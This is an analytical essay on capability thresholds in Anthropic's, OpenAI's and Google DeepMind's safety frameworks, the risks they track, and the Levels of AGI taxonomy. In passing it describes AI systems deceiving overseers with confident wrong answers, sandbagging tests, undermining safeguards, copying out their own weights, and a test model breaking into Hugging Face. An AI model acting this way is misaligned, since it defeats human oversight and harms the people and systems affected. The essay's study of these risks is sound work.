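# Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks as markers of stages in the AI transition

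## Capability thresholds, transition stages and three kinds of risk

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says risk rises and stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, each publish a safety framework based on such thresholds. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks for their own rules. The frameworks divide the more or less continuous improvement of AI into steps, as does the Levels of AGI, a 2023 taxonomy in which Google DeepMind researchers graded AI systems by performance and generality.

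The day a model crosses a capability threshold could mark the start of a new and more dangerous period of AI, depending on what the threshold measures and the kind of danger in question.

### The if-then rule

The reasoning behind a threshold is conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, states the general rule that once a model has a dangerous capability X, its developer must have matching safeguards Y in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays.

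The primer's main example is a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy or even keep the model.

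One reason to fix the rule in advance is that the safeguards take a long time to build. Users could "jailbreak" the models of 2024, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their own rules, and anyone with the weights could remove the training that made a model refuse. A conditional rule fixed in advance can also be accepted both by people who expect a dangerous capability within a year and by people who think it will never arrive, since the sceptics expect the rule to require little of them beyond testing.

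*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing capability thresholds. A good threshold should rest on a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm, concern very large damage (for instance, a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion), and call for safeguards that are hard to put in place. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be concrete enough to guide the design of a decisive test. These criteria help identify dangers that deserve preparation, but they don't address whether one danger has overtaken another.

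Anthropic's earlier policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defined a capability threshold as a preset level that signals both a meaningful increase in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. A company sets its own rule for when to upgrade, but it can be wrong about whether risk meaningfully increases at that level.

### Misuse, misalignment and concentration of power

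"Risk" here covers at least three dangers, which differ mainly in who causes the harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the same distinction to separate the risks that Google DeepMind works on.

Misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm, such as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The hacker is the adversary, and the developer did not want the attack.

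Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that provides confident answers that withstand scrutiny from its human overseers, even though the system knows the answers are wrong. (They use "knows" very broadly, to include biases that a model has merely picked up in training.) The harm comes from the AI system, and no human has to have wanted it.

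Concentration of power means a small group, company or state using AI to gain lasting control over others. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a head of state who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Even dictators today depend on people who might refuse an order, and replacing those people would remove that check. Davidson et al. consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to use AI to seize power.

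A coup carried out with AI also involves people using AI to cause harm, but it needs its own heading because of the culprit's position. Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, and the usual defences assume a well-meaning developer guarding against a hostile customer. Those defences do not help much when the threat is the developer's own chief executive or a government that the developer cannot refuse.

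Power can also concentrate without anyone plotting to seize it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats such concentration as a systemic risk, which arises from how AI fits into society and the economy. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, so by this measure power is currently fairly spread out. Those shares could shift a little each year without anyone being responsible. An if-then rule is hard to apply to such gradual change, and the Carnegie Endowment primer concedes the same about risks that build up over many small incidents.

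The three kinds of risk overlap. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company. A would-be dictator might also stage a coup with AI systems that later take power for themselves. The distinction is still useful because the three kinds of risk have different remedies.

### Why stages would matter

A transition stage is a period in AI development in which the main dangers, and therefore the right priorities, differ from those before and after. Such stages may not exist, since all three risks could grow together, leaving no shift for a threshold to mark. If they do exist, anyone allocating a fixed budget of money or researchers would want to know which stage they are in, and especially which risk is growing.

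Expert opinion does not currently answer that question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted in late 2025, in which 272 participants gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new AI-specific mitigations, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralization and about 17% for misalignment. With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, these estimates fell to 12%, 11% and 9%, respectively.

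The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval is 15% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for power centralization. More importantly, each estimate covers the whole five years, so a risk that peaks in 2026 could receive the same number as one that barely exists until 2029.

Misjudging the stage could increase risk as well as waste effort, because work on one risk can aggravate another. A system that reliably follows instructions, for example, will also follow them for someone who wants to misuse it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they hold that alignment need not do so in principle.

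A similar conflict exists between preventing misuse and preventing concentration of power. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, writing in a personal capacity, describes it as a tension between control and distribution. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted parties keeps terrorists from getting them, but it also leaves the models in few hands, which people worried about concentrated power want to avoid. Which policy is better depends in part on which danger is larger at the time.

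### What makes a definition operational

An operational definition gives us a way to tell whether a stage has begun, because it specifies what observation would settle whether a term applies. The physicist P. W. Bridgman put the idea in its most extreme form in 1927, when he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). For practical purposes, a weaker standard is enough: two people who disagree about whether the term applies should know what evidence would settle their disagreement.

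The official dating of American recessions shows how this can work and what its drawbacks are. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the monthly figures the committee consults, including employment, real income and industrial production. It doesn't give them fixed weights, so the members have to use judgment.

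They also wait before announcing a turning point, an approach that NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes as "retrospective". Since 1980, the announcements have come between 4 and 21 months after the turning point. The committee announced the peak of December 2007 on 1 December 2008, when the recession was almost a year old. Because it waits, it has not had to change any announced date since its creation in 1978.

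The press often prefers a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Anyone can apply it without a committee, but it misses the 2001 recession and relies on figures that statisticians later revise. According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, when the committee announced the 2007 peak, official estimates still showed GDP in each of the first two quarters of 2008 above its level at the end of 2007. Under the two-quarter rule, the committee would have had to wait another year and a half for the necessary revision.

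A rule that everyone can apply may still track something slightly different from what people care about. A date that is known only a year late is far more useful to a historian than to someone deciding where to put effort now.

Capability thresholds, by contrast, tend to give dates that are too early. Because tests are imperfect and safeguards take time to build, a developer can leave what the Carnegie Endowment primer calls a "buffer" and act when evaluations suggest that a capability is fairly near. This is sensible for safety, but it makes the stages of the transition harder to date, since a company may switch on its safeguards well before the danger arrives and AI has no committee to correct the date afterwards.

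### Four tests for a threshold

Developers wrote the thresholds to trigger safeguards and never promised that they would mark stages of the transition. Explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted the original version to be an internal "forcing function" that would lead staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It had also hoped that other companies and governments would act when a model crossed a threshold, which is closer to marking a stage, but it reported that this had largely not worked out. A threshold could therefore trigger safeguards as intended without marking a shift among misuse, misalignment and concentration of power.

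With that allowance made, a threshold marks a shift in a given risk to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. Does it name that risk?
2. Would informed assessors agree that a model has crossed it?
3. Does the crossing coincide with a change in the risk?
4. Do the safeguards it triggers act on that risk?

A threshold for help with biological weapons clearly concerns the risk of misuse. The risk is harder to name for automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) observes that this capability has no single path to harm and could worsen both power concentration and loss of control to AI systems. An observer who learned that a model had crossed such a threshold would have reason to worry more, but would not know which risk to shift effort toward.

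Even the companies that set capability thresholds have had trouble getting agreement on whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were also too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

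Outsiders are in an even worse position because companies often rely on internal tests that third parties cannot check, as Anterola and colleagues note. Incentives are also a problem. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic admitted its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The economists on the NBER committee do not face such consequences when they announce a recession.

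Suppose everyone does agree that a model has crossed. The risk may still not have changed that day, because risk depends on more than the model. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by each success. A more capable model can raise N or P, but so can other things. The authors therefore multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. They set it at 1 for access through a public online service and below 1 for restricted access, and it can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights. Two equally capable models can thus carry quite different risks, and the risk can jump on the day of a release without any model crossing anything. It can also stay flat through a crossing, if suppliers of synthetic DNA,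 for example, screen their orders well enough to stop the weapon from getting made.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes many company thresholds for leaving it unclear whether they assess a model's raw capability or its capability in particular circumstances, such as in the hands of a novice or an expert attacker. For concentration of power, the circumstances probably matter more. Two of the three risk factors for coups that Davidson and colleagues identify depend on governments and armies deploying AI systems, which tests of a model alone could not detect.

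The safeguards also show which danger the drafters had in mind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that policies across developers call for tighter security for the weights and stronger protections on deployment as a model approaches a threshold. Both mostly keep dangerous capabilities away from outsiders, so they address misuse. Shah and colleagues add different defences against misalignment, including training methods meant to produce an aligned model and monitoring that treats the model as an untrusted insider.

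Davidson and colleagues want developers to guard against a seizure of power by sharing capabilities with several independent parties and building security that holds even against the developers' own senior executives. A company that responds to crossing a capability threshold by keeping its strongest model for itself and a few vetted partners has probably reduced misuse, but it has also given that small group an advantage over everyone else.

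## How the three company frameworks define and detect a level

The word "level" means something different in each company's framework. Anthropic uses it for a tier of safeguards, OpenAI for a threshold within one area of capability, such as cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind for the minimum ability a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm. None of the companies now grades a model as a whole. A model can be well above the threshold in cybersecurity and below it in AI research, so the frameworks offer no single scale for measuring overall AI progress.

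Anthropic did start with such a scale, and its reasons for dropping it are relevant to whether AI development comes in stages at all.

### Anthropic: from levels to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-3 model was one that required ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company dismantled this arrangement.

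In October 2024 Anthropic stopped applying the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) to models and began using it for a group of technical and operational safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined when the company needed those safeguards. This let Anthropic match safeguards to a specific ability instead of having to classify the whole model.

In the same revision, Anthropic turned one of its original thresholds into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. In 2023 it had planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. Crossing the 2023 threshold would therefore not have been a reliable sign that a dangerous period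 had begun.

In its next change, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Planning one level ahead makes sense if dangerous abilities arrive together, so that a model able to help with weapons is also about ready to automate research. If they arrive separately, "the next level" has no definite content. Anthropic offered no data for its remark, which was about the practicalities of writing a policy. Still, the remark complicates any attempt to use ASLs as stages, because the company that defined the levels concluded that capabilities did not naturally fall into them.

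Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, reduced the ASLs to a label for the present. Anthropic still uses them to describe the safeguards it maintains for existing models. For future capabilities it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", and it now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. The policy in force, version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds:

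- AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- AI systems that can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where people rely heavily on the systems and give them access to sensitive assets.
- AI systems that automate or dramatically accelerate research and development in key domains, above all in AI itself.

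Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds. The threshold for misaligned systems depends on both what a system can do and what people let it do, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists both its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For the threshold on new types of weapon, it recommends that developers protect their models well enough that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak or steal them. It expects this to require roughly level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 measures to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

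Anthropic justifies the split by citing a collective action problem. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, apart from some promises that depend on what competitors do. So a model can cross a threshold without triggering all the safeguards Anthropic thinks are needed for that capability.

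Anthropic's method of detecting when a model crosses a threshold has become less mechanical. The 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was still sufficiently far from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate a crossing too early. It also dropped its fixed safety margin, a "6× buffer", because it considered the science of testing too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

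Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report presents the evidence on each model, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and states whether the company believes it has crossed any of the thresholds. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or if it has an internal model with significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

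The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

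The threshold definitions also change. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic changed its definition for automated research twice and its definition for new weapons once. Anyone who uses a threshold crossing to date a stage has to check which definition was in force at the time.

### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the bottom two because they had played no part in the company's decisions. It kept High, for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

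OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Of all the levels in the three frameworks, Critical comes closest to describing a new stage, because it is meant to mark a change in the kind of threat. But OpenAI assigns levels separately for each area, so a model that is Critical in cybersecurity may be neither High nor Critical in AI research.

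OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for harm.
3. Severe: the harm meets the definition above.
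4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop or repair it.

The three tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed five other capabilities in "research categories", which it studies but does not grade as High or Critical. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern what an AI system might do on its own: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Most of the abilities a misaligned system would need therefore have no threshold in this framework.

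OpenAI included persuasion as a category in the first version of its framework and removed it in the second, saying it did not meet the criteria. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter. The fifth criterion makes it hard to include harms that build up slowly and could still be undone, which would also exclude many gradual shifts of power.

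To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts attacking the model or a laboratory study. If the group decides it has, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections are sufficient.

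The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, doubts that any of these bodies would successfully object to what the leadership wanted. Accounts also differ on who now does the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

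OpenAI has since added a second set of levels, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Three numbered tiers apply to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks largely repeat the descriptions of High and Critical, but the threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Manipulation is again listed as a risk, though without a worked-out set of tiers. OpenAI can therefore rate the same model on two scales that cover different risks and define severe harm differently.

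In 2025, OpenAI had not specified which safeguards would be enough for a model with Critical capability. It wrote that it would respond to such capability by halting further development until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI had to address the question of safeguards because of a model called Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the company would "evolve" the framework. A second reason for the change was that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

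OpenAI paused one form of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other Astra workloads stayed paused. It is hard to judge whether this partial halt satisfied the framework, which is unclear on whether the requirement to halt applies to a model that only might be Critical.

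On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical. The document still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework, and OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026. If it did not, the first Critical model arrived before the update that was supposed to precede it.

### Google DeepMind: one model's path through the process

Google DeepMind's thresholds appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1. Google published the first version in May 2024 and the second and third in February and September 2025. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need.

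Three of Google's five CCLs concern misuse, through weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the other two concern the acceleration and automation of AI research. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google has so far defined two TCLs, one for weapons and one for models that can evade human control.

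If Google trains a new model with unusually strong biology skills, it carries out a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release. The core of the assessment is a set of early warning evaluations, which test the model on the specific scenarios that worry Google. Testers give the model extra software tools and computing power to bring out what it can do. The results show how close the model is to each threshold.

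Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, because a model that is safely below the CCL today could have a successor that passes it before anyone runs the full tests again. The biology model could pass the alert threshold for weapons without having reached the CCL. Google would then examine how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan.

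If the model is getting close to the CCL, the plan will usually be for Google to start applying safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and tightening the security of its weights. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was badly placed, but it means that an alert alone is weak evidence of a new level of danger.

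Google then continues to train the model and checks whether each new version has gained enough ability to need another full assessment. If a version reaches the CCL, Google has to assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and support its assessment with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, open to examination, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews the argument before the external release, and Google can revise it later if monitoring reveals new problems.

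If a model reached only the TCL for weapons, Google would still test it, apply safeguards and assess the residual risk, but TCLs have no alert thresholds and require no safety case.

The route also depends on the type of danger. For weapons and other misuse, the review of safeguards covers only external releases, because Google considers its ordinary controls on employees sufficient. For automated AI research and misalignment, the review also covers high-risk internal deployment, such as building Google's own security systems, because a model that works against its developer can do harm without being released.

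Google gives much less detail than the other two companies about who makes these decisions. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to the "appropriate governance function", without naming an officer or a committee. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform government authorities and may inform other organisations. The framework does not commit Google to telling the public, so outsiders could learn late, or not at all, that a model has reached a CCL.

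The main features of the three frameworks compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What the company classifies | Capabilities and uses of AI systems; ASLs describe current safeguards | Capabilities in three tracked categories | Capabilities in four risk domains |
| Levels | Four thresholds, with no common ranking | Two in each category, High and Critical | Five CCLs and two lower TCLs |
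| How it detects a crossing | Overall judgment, explained in Risk Reports | Automated tests, with deep dives where needed | Early warning evaluations, with alert thresholds for CCLs |
| What follows | The company's own plan, plus stronger recommendations for the industry | Safeguards before deployment (High) or already during development (Critical) | Safeguards and a residual risk assessment, plus a safety case for CCLs |
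| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed governance body |

### Showing a capability and failing to rule it out

All three companies have to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. A company could declare a threshold crossed only when someone has shown that the model has the dangerous capability, or as soon as the company can no longer show that the model lacks it. The date of the crossing depends a good deal on this choice.

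There can be a long period in which a developer can neither establish that a model has a capability nor rule it out, because many tests give clear results in only one direction. A model that fails an exam on laboratory methods is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If it passes, it might be able to do so, or it might only be good at answering exam questions. OpenAI says that some of its own evaluations can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it.

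A simplified model shows how the two standards pull the dates apart. Let *c* be the capability that the tests measure, *T* the threshold and *b* the margin by which the tests might be wrong in either direction. A company that has to rule the capability out will declare a crossing once

*c* + *b* ≥ *T*,

because the true capability might then already be at the threshold. A company that waits for proof will declare it only when

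*c* − *b* ≥ *T*.

If measured capability rises at a steady rate *g*, the two declarations are 2*b*/*g* apart. With a margin of three points and progress of one point a month, the cautious company declares the threshold crossed six months before the other, although both have the same model and the same test results. Real capabilities can't be measured on a single scale like this, but better tests would still bring the dates closer together.

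Developers have good reason to prefer the earlier date. A false alarm leads to extra expense and delay, whereas a missed crossing could leave a dangerous model on the market without adequate protection. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the affirmative case, which put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as past a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule this out. Under Google's framework, a model reaches the TCL for misalignment when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

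OpenAI reached its judgment on Astra in two steps. On 7 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra did meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

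The change from "may" to "does" took only 25 days. Hacking is easier to test than biological capability because an exploit either works on the target system or fails, while the equivalent test in biology is a slow laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported. A company that applies the rule-out standard everywhere will therefore tend to declare biological thresholds crossed long before anyone can confirm the capability, and cyber thresholds only shortly before. The order of its announcements may partly reflect how hard each capability is to test.

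The rule-out standard moves a crossing earlier only if the safety margin is wide enough. In 2025 OpenAI described its test results as a lower bound on what a model could do, since users might later find better ways to draw out its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the purpose of these tests is to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a safety buffer for better techniques. Without a buffer, a company may believe it has ruled out a capability that users discover a month after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now mentions "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figures for them.

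When a company announces that it cannot rule out a capability, the announcement partly reflects the limits of its tests. If a better test later showed that the model lacked the capability, the company could withdraw the announcement even though neither the model nor the danger had changed.

### Why rivals' safeguards affect the response

All three frameworks allow a company's safeguards for a model over a threshold to vary with marginal risk. This is the risk the model adds to what other available models already pose.

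Suppose a company has a model that can help a beginner make a weapon. If no competitor offers a similar model, the company's refusals may stop an attacker. If a competitor already offers the same help with hardly any restrictions, the attacker can use that model instead. Strict safeguards on the first company's model would then prevent few attacks, but would still cost money and annoy legitimate users. The model's capability is the same in both cases, and only the competitor's behaviour differs.

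The companies differ in how much weight they give this argument. Google lists the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models among the factors it uses to decide whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It may also lower the security it recommends for a model's weights if similar models have weaker protection.

OpenAI can relax its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The critique of the 2025 framework welcomes the promise to disclose such a change, but its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals.

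Anthropic's framework requires more scrutiny when the company argues that its marginal risk is small. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the Risk Report, but if this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it.

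The reasoning is sound for one company, but it can go wrong when several companies use it at once. Each can point to the others' models as a risk that exists anyway, which leaves none of them much reason to adopt full protections. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more careful than the other developer limits this problem, but OpenAI could meet it by being only slightly more careful than a very careless competitor.

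This also means that a company's response when its model crosses a threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous the period is. Total risk may be highest when many companies offer a dangerous capability with weak safeguards, but each company's marginal contribution then looks smallest and its case for relaxing its safeguards looks strongest. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its share of the risk is limited.

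## The Levels of AGI: performance, generality and autonomy

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed the Levels of AGI taxonomy to grade AI systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The taxonomy provides an overall measure of AI progress, which the company frameworks lack. The researchers also suggested which dangers to expect at different points on this scale.

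*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions of AGI. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, for example, had proposed giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Two researchers had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues agree that range is crucial, but object that a system that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong is not yet good enough. Their taxonomy therefore grades systems on both how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do.

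### Performance and generality

A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples date from 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
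| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
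| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Older versions of the paper call Level 4 "Virtuoso". From Level 2 upwards, "skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers.

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level or better on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was still at the Emerging level for most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues classed it as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI best matched most earlier definitions of AGI and might bring rapid social change.

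Six principles guided the design:

1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. An AGI need not be conscious or think like a human.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, and "metacognitive" ones such as knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Judge a system's potential. If it could do a job, it counts, even if the law or simple caution keeps anyone from using it.
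5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than the usual benchmarks.
6. Describe the whole path to AGI instead of a single finish line, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

The fourth principle defines levels by what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed, which limits their use as markers of stages in the AI transition. A model could reach Expert AGI and stay in the laboratory for a year without displacing any workers.

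### Autonomy, and where the dangers appear

Morris and colleagues covered actual use with a second scale, which describes how much of a task people hand over to the AI system. Each of its levels comes with example risks that it introduces:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely with | Example risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching on paper | No AI | None beyond existing ones |
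| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts | Using a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI; Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI; Competent AGI | Treating AI as human; rapid societal change |
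| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui; mass job losses; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not available in 2023) | Exceptional AGI; ASI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

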